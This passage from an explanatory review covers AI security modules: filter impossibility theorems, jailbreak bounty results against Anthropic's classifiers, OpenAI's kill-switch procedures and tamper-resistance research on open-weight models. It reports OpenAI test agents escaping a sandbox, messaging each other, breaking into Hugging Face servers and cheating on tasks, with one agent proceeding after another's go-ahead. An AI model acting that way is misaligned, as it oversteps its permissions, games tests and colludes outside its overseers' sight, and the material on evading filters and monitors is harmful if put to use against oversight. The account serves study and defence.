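Ball and colleagues also prove results for stronger filters. In the table, a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Polynomial time" is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

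| What the filter screens | What the attacker has | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No secret shared with the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | A secret key shared with the model | One-way functions exist | Any that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | A public key belonging to the model | Public-key encryption exists | Any that run in polynomial time |
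| Outputs | A model that hides harm in its answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model |

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on. These filters also fail if the hidden message can survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark would.

The theorems show that a model exists which no such filter can guard, but they don't establish whether any model in actual use is like that. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs are artificial, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to appear in practice. They mention a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. The worry is fairly concrete for downloaded models, since whoever publishes an altered copy could give it a secret key on purpose.

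Even without cryptography, anything the model can understand and the filter can't is a way past the filter. The obvious remedy is a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all, and who would check the filter. These are reasonable objections to a general-purpose filter, but they are weaker for a filter with a narrow job, because developers can train and test it for that job alone.

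The theorems do not cover several kinds of module. A prompt can hide a message only if innocent prompts are varied enough, so a robot that accepts just 50 fixed commands leaves almost no room for one, as with Anderson's user who is limited to set queries. An output filter may catch the result of a prompt that the first filter missed, if the harm is obvious in the answer. The theorem about outputs applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that contains subtle discrimination. A proof checker can be far weaker than the model because it refuses everything that comes without a proof, but it therefore also blocks most innocent requests.

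Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model's weights and architecture cannot make it safe. Their theorems don't cover a module that reads the model's internal activity, which could in principle look for an encrypted request after the model had decrypted it. But such a module would have to understand that activity, and anyone who holds the model's weights could remove it too.

### Binding a module to open code

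If holders can strip out a module, perhaps a developer could scramble the model and module together so that nobody could separate them. Computer scientists call this obfuscation, which means turning a program into another that does the same thing but that nobody can understand. The argument has two premises. The first is that if obfuscation hides everything about a program except its behaviour, a holder cannot find and remove the module. The second is that such obfuscation is possible for any program, including an AI model with a module attached.

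Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that the second premise is false. They defined perfect obfuscation as scrambling a program's code so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn by feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs.

Barak and colleagues' counterexample starts from two small programs. The first contains a long secret password and a secret reply. It gives the reply if it receives the password, and otherwise gives zero. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on the same password, and outputs one if the secret reply comes back. Somebody who could only send inputs to the two programs would never guess the password, so they couldn't tell the first program from a dummy that always gives zero. But if they had the code, they could feed the first program to the second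 and immediately tell whether it was the dummy, however heavily both were scrambled. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program that no method can perfectly obfuscate.

This rules out a method that works for all programs. It doesn't show that a guarded AI model is among the programs that can't be obfuscated, so obfuscation might still work for one. Barak and colleagues proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a piece of scrambled code came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a powerful tool for building other cryptography, such as the time-lock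 puzzles that Ball and colleagues mention.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is not enough to make a security module inseparable from its model. Its guarantee applies only to two programs that behave identically, and a model behaves differently with its module than without it. The definition therefore doesn't ensure that the unguarded model stays hidden inside the guarded one. Known methods are also far too slow for practical programs, let alone for a model with billions of weights.

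Even perfect obfuscation would only limit the holder to what a hosted model's customer can do, without a provider to watch for abuse or withdraw a faulty version. He could try unlimited prompts in private, or train a new model on the answers and leave out the module. Honest users would lose most of the benefits of openness, because they could not study or usefully modify a program they could not understand. Outside inspectors could not examine the module either, which would defeat the purpose of Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to verify. A developer who wants to keep holders from accessing the unguarded model therefore has to rely on secure hardware or withhold the weights.

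### The least careful holder

Once a model is public, its safety depends on everyone who has a copy. Suppose that 10,000 people hold a model and that each of them, independently, has one chance in 1,000 of removing the module. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

On average, ten holders will remove the module. If one unguarded copy is enough to cause a disaster, and someone will eventually use one that way, then a module that holders can remove cannot prevent the disaster.

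In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt look for ways to make a good outcome more likely, but don't claim to guarantee one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

Making removal less likely for each holder helps less than one might expect. If developers made it ten times less likely, the chance of at least one removal among the 10,000 holders would still be 63%. Lowering that to 1% would require each holder's chance to fall to about one in a million. If 3 million people then downloaded the model, about a month's downloads for gpt-oss-120b, the chance of at least one removal would rise to 95%.

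The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Suppose that removal requires a trick that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever being discovered, and that every holder uses it once it is. Each holder's probability of removing the module is the same as before, but the chance that anyone removes it drops from 99.995% to 0.1%. The risk then depends on how hard the module is for the most skilled holder to defeat, and hardly at all on the average holder's ability or carelessness, because the most skilled holder can publish an altered copy for the rest.

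How much it matters that some owners remove the security module depends on the harm. A household robot without a module mainly endangers the people in the house. If ten owners in 10,000 remove it, the other 9,990 households are still protected, and few people would call that a failure. Seat belts are useful in the same way, since they protect the people who wear them even if others don't. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, the other households would be no safer for having kept their own modules. The ten are also unlikely to be a random sample, because people who plan to do harm have the strongest reason to remove the module. The module therefore mostly prevents accidents and impulsive misuse.

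Better odds that safeguards will hold may also give people time to prepare. If nobody removes the safeguards from a dangerous model for a year, others have that year to develop vaccines or repair vulnerable software.

### Delaying an inevitable failure

Delay could also make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, three philosophers, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, and a fall that would have broken a bone may then kill her. It would be wrong to give her the chalk. They think that safety measures for AI may work in the same way:

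1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't add safety measures.

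Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which readers who reject the conclusion must choose a premise to give up. They don't extend it to door locks or sterile surgical instruments, because a lock doesn't help create more dangerous burglars. For the same reason, the argument hardly applies to a module that stops a household robot from crushing someone's hand. It is stronger against a module whose main effect is to reassure investors and regulators so that a company can release something more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention that AI that seems safe will attract more funding.

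Optimists deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if the AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief shift towards harm might be enough to cause disaster.

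A made-up example shows how effective a module must be for this reply to hold. Suppose the first failure would kill 20,000 people without a module, but 100,000 with one because it would come later. Judged by the first failure alone, the module is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of preventing that failure altogether. It would be optimistic to expect that of any design proposed so far.

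Others propose mitigation, which accepts that AI systems will fail and tries to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think that larger disasters are harder to undo, and that mitigation may spread out the times at which failures occur. A wider spread raises the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate with time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is unchanged but the expected damage rises to 125.

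The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that one should count all the harm, not just the harm from the first failure. Their example is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They agree about this case but answer that the future of AI is less certain, and that losing the village might save the town, perhaps because the town would then take more safety measures.

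This answer exposes a weakness in the argument. The climber's early fall saves her life because it ends the climb. An early AI disaster would have the same benefit only if people responded by stopping, slowing down or making later systems safer. If they carried on as before, the later disaster would still come, and in the made-up example 120,000 people would die instead of 100,000. If they responded with better safeguards, then safeguards work, and it is hard to see why anybody should wait for a disaster before building them. The argument is most convincing where the early failure leads people to stop.

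Cappelen and colleagues also describe a measure to which their argument might not apply. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab them on the way down, so she might be hurt less even if she fell from higher up. Similarly, a cap on a robot's motor current prevents some dangerous movements and limits the force of any that the rest of the module fails to stop.

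## Security modules on hosted models: tests and operating record

The theorems about filters consider any mathematically possible attacker. Since 2025, some companies that host models have published figures on how well their security modules withstand real attackers. Many of these modules are classifiers, which someone with their own copy of the model could switch off but a customer of a hosted model can't.

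### How a classifier module works

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds its classifiers from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this policy a constitution. It lists in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is on the permitted side, for example, and purifying restricted ones is on the forbidden side. The rest is largely automatic:

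1. A language model without safety training writes many requests on both sides of the line, together with answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some of them as jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards.
3. Developers fine-tune two classifiers on the results, one for requests and one for answers. They add a stock of harmless material so that the classifiers don't become too suspicious.
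4. When a customer sends a request, the first classifier scores it, and the system refuses if the score is above a threshold.
5. Otherwise the model starts to answer. The second classifier produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of one, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

The score in the last step is an estimate of

p(the whole answer is harmful | the first k tokens).

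The classifier is trained to predict a complete answer's label from its beginning. This lets the system show customers an answer word by word and still stop it partway through.

Anyone with the policy can see what the classifier is supposed to block, whereas nobody could read the rules of the artificial conscience in the text games. Developers can also change the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Only testing can show whether the classifier follows the policy.

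### The 2025 experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 made a serious attempt, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though Anthropic says "over 3,000" because the estimate ranges from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary customers' traffic, which was too much for any company to sell it.

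A follow-up analysis of this test compares safety training, which changes the model's weights, with a separate module. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the attackers' requests against different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because the attackers had often watered down their questions. The usual safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the request classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

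The second system was meant for actual use. It covered only chemical weapons, and its classifiers came from a smaller and cheaper model than the one they guarded. This time software generated the attacks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. (The paper itself says "less than 5%".) The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power.

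Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over roughly 3,700 hours. The module withstood them for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

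Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A grading program told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out in the laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and in normal operation it would have repaired them. Both points are fair, but a government or a rich criminal group could spend far more than a few thousand hours on an attack, and it would not report what it found.

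The 4.4% figure also gives little idea of how the module would fare against an attack that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. Anthropic kept some attack techniques out of the training data to see how the classifiers would cope with unfamiliar ones, but it still had to collect or devise every technique in the test. Further testing soon found two types of attack that it had not thought of.

### The 2026 version

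*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer, because some exchanges look harmful only when both are seen together. Attacks of this sort also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one model's score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the wide gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

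Their first remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. This worked better but cost half as much again to run. They then put a much cheaper check in front of it, called a probe. While a model writes, it produces a long list of internal values for each token. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of values, w and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed a. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough for the probe to pass it on to the full classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores.

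Besides saving money, the probe catches some things that an external classifier misses, and vice versa, because their scores agree less closely than those of two external classifiers. Reading the model's internal activity therefore seems to be one way to make a second check's errors more independent. Ball and colleagues' theorems do not cover modules that read this activity.

The table compares four designs. A serious gap is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

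| Design | Attack attempts | Serious gaps found | Gaps per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
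| Probe first, probe and classifier second | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that it costs roughly 1% as much to run as the model it guards.

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The security gain is less certain, because it rests on finding only one gap in the last design. If that design were as leaky as the first, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 gaps on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also says that wrongful refusals have fallen by 87% since 2025, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall doesn't come from the new architecture, because the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%.

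According to a footnote in the paper, paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the prize programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The number of hours spent attacking a system is therefore a poor measure of its security unless we know who the attackers were.

### What the error rates mean for a large service

Suppose that a hosted model receives 10 million requests a day and that 1,000 of them are harmful. With a miss rate of 4.4%, the module blocks 956 harmful requests and lets 44 through. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 43 is harmful. That share is low because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in this example, not because the classifier is bad.

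The 4.4% is the share of Anthropic's artificial attacks that succeeded, and real attackers may do better or worse. The 0.4% is rounded from an increase of 0.38%, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. If a service received 10 million requests a day, the module would wrongly block about 5,000 of them at the newer rate of 0.05%, compared with 4.4 million turned away at the prototype's 44%.

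Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that they were more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher will be wrongly refused much more often than a novelist.

A determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But those attempts would produce a string of blocked requests from one account, and the provider could investigate or close the account long before the sixteenth attempt.

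A module that lets some attacks through can still be very useful if the harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which is about what their most successful attacker managed. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming that success at one step has no bearing on the next. A universal jailbreak would break that assumption because it works on all ten steps, which is why Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks in particular.

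### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

Computer security is a hard field for a classifier because defenders and attackers make similar requests. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model as of September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

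OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses advanced security work, including writing demonstration attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such work, with wider access for defenders planned later.

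This amounts to Anderson's table of users and permissions. A classifier often can't determine from a request's wording whether the person asking means to repair a system or break into it, but a provider can find out who its customers are. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. None of this would work for a downloaded model, which has no accounts.

Astra has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, added classifiers (some of which read the model's internal activity), and searches its records for abuse afterwards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts about cyberattacks, leaving 8.5% for the other layers to catch. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

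Another module checks the model's own reasoning and actions for misconduct whenever it uses tools, and halts anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT the customer may then review the action and let it continue, while in software that calls the model directly the task ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Models can also sometimes get past monitors of this kind, according to both OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and Anthropic's published tests.

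OpenAI published these figures around the launch, so they come from tests rather than customer use. OpenAI's record of actual failures comes from inside the company.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

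OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to its technical report, OpenAI left out the classifiers that guard its public models because it wanted to measure the full capabilities of the models it was testing. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied the sandbox with software packages, and used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

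The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the right answer to their task by cheating, but expected the grading program to check how they had found it as well. The program did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

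Some agents refused to join in. One recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, paused, and carried on once another agent posted a go-ahead. Trained restraint held in some cases and failed in others. That was not enough, because a few unrestrained agents can cause harm, as can a few holders of a downloaded model.

We can learn little from the breach about how well classifiers work, because none was running. It was a failure of Anderson's first condition, that the check must always be invoked. OpenAI had a good reason to run the test without modules that block attacks, since they would hide how good a model is at attacking. But that reason doesn't apply to monitors that only watch and alert staff, which OpenAI had also left off.

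OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. In later tests, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a new kind of attack would be harder to detect.

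An alert would also have needed somebody to act on it. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the package service to send messages and move through the network, but decided the test could continue. Another team had noticed forbidden internet access a month earlier, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

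OpenAI is the source of most of what is known about the inside of this incident, and it has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its experiments. But it admitted embarrassing facts and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour and publish their own report. Hugging Face provides a partial check on OpenAI's account. It caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, the public might have learned about it much later. The published record probably understates how often such incidents happen, because those that nobody notices go unreported.

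### Updating, withdrawing and stopping a hosted model

A provider can do three things after a failure that the publisher of an open-weight model can't.

A company that hosts its own model can update the security module for all users at once. When Anthropic moves to a better classifier, its customers don't have to install anything, and the old version is no longer in use. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against new models to check that earlier fixes still work, and has a team on call around the clock for new ones.

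A company that hosts a model can also withdraw access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI permanently shut down the research model after the Hugging Face breach. Other companies sell the ability to withdraw access to their customers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the credentials the agent needs.

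Stopping a system mid-task is harder, because somebody has to notice the problem and decide quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure that followed the July breach. Monitors examine what a model does and, where they can, its reasoning. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

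The important change is that the staff on call now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. OpenAI also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the behaviour, so an agent might have about an hour before staff stop it. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents first stole secrets from Hugging Face three days after regaining internet access, but it may not be for a faster model.

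In September the procedure failed its first well-documented trial. A research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

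OpenAI's answer, which it announced in November, is a central service called Control Room. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. Every research job has an identity number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the output ends at most 35 seconds after the stop order. The job's own code can keep running and sending requests, but gets nothing back.

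Of the modules in use at AI companies, Control Room comes closest to a reference monitor. It covers every research job and doesn't rely on the job to obey. Its task is also simple enough that people might be able to verify it, because the monitors and the staff make the difficult judgement of whether something dangerous is going on. If Control Room breaks down, all output that depends on it stops. That is the safe choice, but it means anyone who can knock out the service can halt OpenAI's research.

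These powers last only while the provider controls its own computers. In July the agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. If an agent used such access to copy a model to outside computers, Control Room could not stop that copy from running.

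## Experiments on safeguards trained into open-weight models

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot stop copies from running. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy can also run it without external filters. A security module that is meant to last therefore has to be in the weights, unless secure hardware enforces the rules.

Someone who holds an open-weight model can also change its weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how laborious it is to undo the safeguards.

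Researchers usually measure how long a safeguard lasts in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training program shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safeguards consistently fail within dozens of steps. Researchers who design special defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

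Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a poison, but this leaves the knowledge in the model. They can instead keep the subject out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. A lack of knowledge seems a more durable safeguard than refusal, because someone who has the weights can't extract what the model doesn't contain. Much of the experimental work has tested whether unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

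### Training against simulated tampering

One of the most closely examined defences is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) present in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer attacks the model over and over during training and adjusts it so that the attacks achieve less:

1. Take a finished model and add an ordinary safeguard. To make the model forget a dangerous subject, for instance, the developer trains it until texts on that subject produce internal activity that resembles random noise.
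2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
3. Measure how much the attacker has recovered.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

The adjustment in step 4 has a two-part objective. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

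λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

The first part is about safety and the second about ability:

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over all the attacks used in training.
- D_TR is a collection of texts on the dangerous subject. L_TR is a penalty that is low if the attacked model still does badly on them.
- D_retain is a collection of harmless texts, and L_retain is a penalty for losing ability on them.
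- λ_TR and λ_retain are fixed numbers that determine how much each part counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

The safety penalty applies to the attacked model. Ordinary safety training has no such term, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer a safeguard that lasts over one that fails at the first step of an attack.

The ability penalty is itself a sum, averaged over the harmless texts x:

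L_retain = average of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ].

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next word of x. The other term compares the internal values h that the model computes while reading x with those it computed with θ₀, its weights before this stage of training. This comparison keeps the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.

The choice of safety penalty was crucial. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the first few steps of an attack go badly wrong, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model assigns every possible next word the same probability. With this penalty, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

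They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and tested it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but not the dangerous details, so they measure the danger only indirectly. Guessing would score 25%. They ran 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, most of them for 500 steps. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers, and "older method" refers to an unlearning technique called RMU.

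| Subject | No safeguard | Older method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Ordinary knowledge without TAR | Ordinary knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR does far better than the older method, which the attacks undid almost completely. But it lowers the model's score on ordinary knowledge by 10.6 percentage points, a large drop for a company that competes on test scores.

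A determined holder can try several attacks on several copies of the model and keep the best result, so the most successful attack is a better guide to what he can achieve than the average. Of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, 18 left the model scoring 30% or below, six brought it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, nearly the score of the model without a safeguard.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded (61.7% according to the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

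### The claim of thousands of steps

These results are from the conference paper. According to its summary, the safeguards survive "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. In a September 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) had written "thousands of steps", based on 28 attacks that ran for up to 5,000 steps.

That December, a team from Princeton and Google released *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined TAR and another safeguard called RepNoise. The team first reran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, using the model and code that the TAR team had published. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. The published code always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples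 and ran each attack five times. In the best run of each attack, the model scored above 60%, close to its score before the safeguard was added.

The TAR team's figures were within the range of the new results, so the team had reported what it saw, but it had seen only one possible outcome of each attack. If an attack has just a one in five chance of working, someone who has the model's weights and makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

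RepNoise did no better. Its developers had reported that a model protected by it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with three training settings, and with two of them the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the safeguard. They also found that three-quarters of the questions in the RepNoise test had appeared in the safeguard's training data, which makes a test easier to pass.

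Neither safeguard seems to have removed the knowledge about weapons that it was supposed to remove. Qi and colleagues asked an early version of the TAR model the same biology questions in a slightly different format, without changing its weights, and its score rose from the level of guessing to more than 45%. They also retrained both protected models on material that contained none of the forbidden content, and much of the lost ability came back. The models couldn't have learned about weapons from that material, so they must still have had the knowledge.

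Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR depends on disrupting the first few steps of an attack. If they are right, TAR has much the same weakness that its developers had found in the earlier approach.

The developers fixed the problem with the question format in an updated model, but Qi and colleagues found that this model overreacted to harmless biology questions. It also did noticeably worse than the original on a wider range of tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused. None of these side effects had shown up in the original tests, which were not designed to detect them.

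Qi and colleagues also criticise how the TAR team calculated its average. Of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 used the same approach and the same data with different settings. Only two were of the type that both teams found most effective. The average therefore mostly reflects how well TAR resists the approach used in those 20 attacks.

They suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers don't take the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened, and they can judge whether 15 minutes is long enough for guards to arrive. A model's rating could likewise specify the kinds of tampering it covers and the number of steps. The comparison is limited, however, because no guards are on the way when someone tampers with his own copy of a model at home.

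In February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues posted the revised version, in which they claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps. They now assumed an attacker with a budget of 500 steps instead of 1,000 to 5,000. They reported 26 attacks on the biology safeguard instead of 28, and averaged three runs of each with different random seeds. The lower step count comes with shorter tests and a weaker assumed attacker, and does not measure the point at which the safeguard fails.

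The revised paper's main text doesn't explain the change. The re-evaluation is the most likely reason, because it came out between the two versions, and the revised paper cites it and thanks five of its authors for discussions. But this is an inference from the dates and the changed tests.

### TamperBench

One team's re-examination of two safeguards can't show how the rest compare. Researchers had tested their defences with different attacks and different measures of success, so doing well in one team's test was weak evidence that a defence would do well in another's. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to run the same tests on many models.

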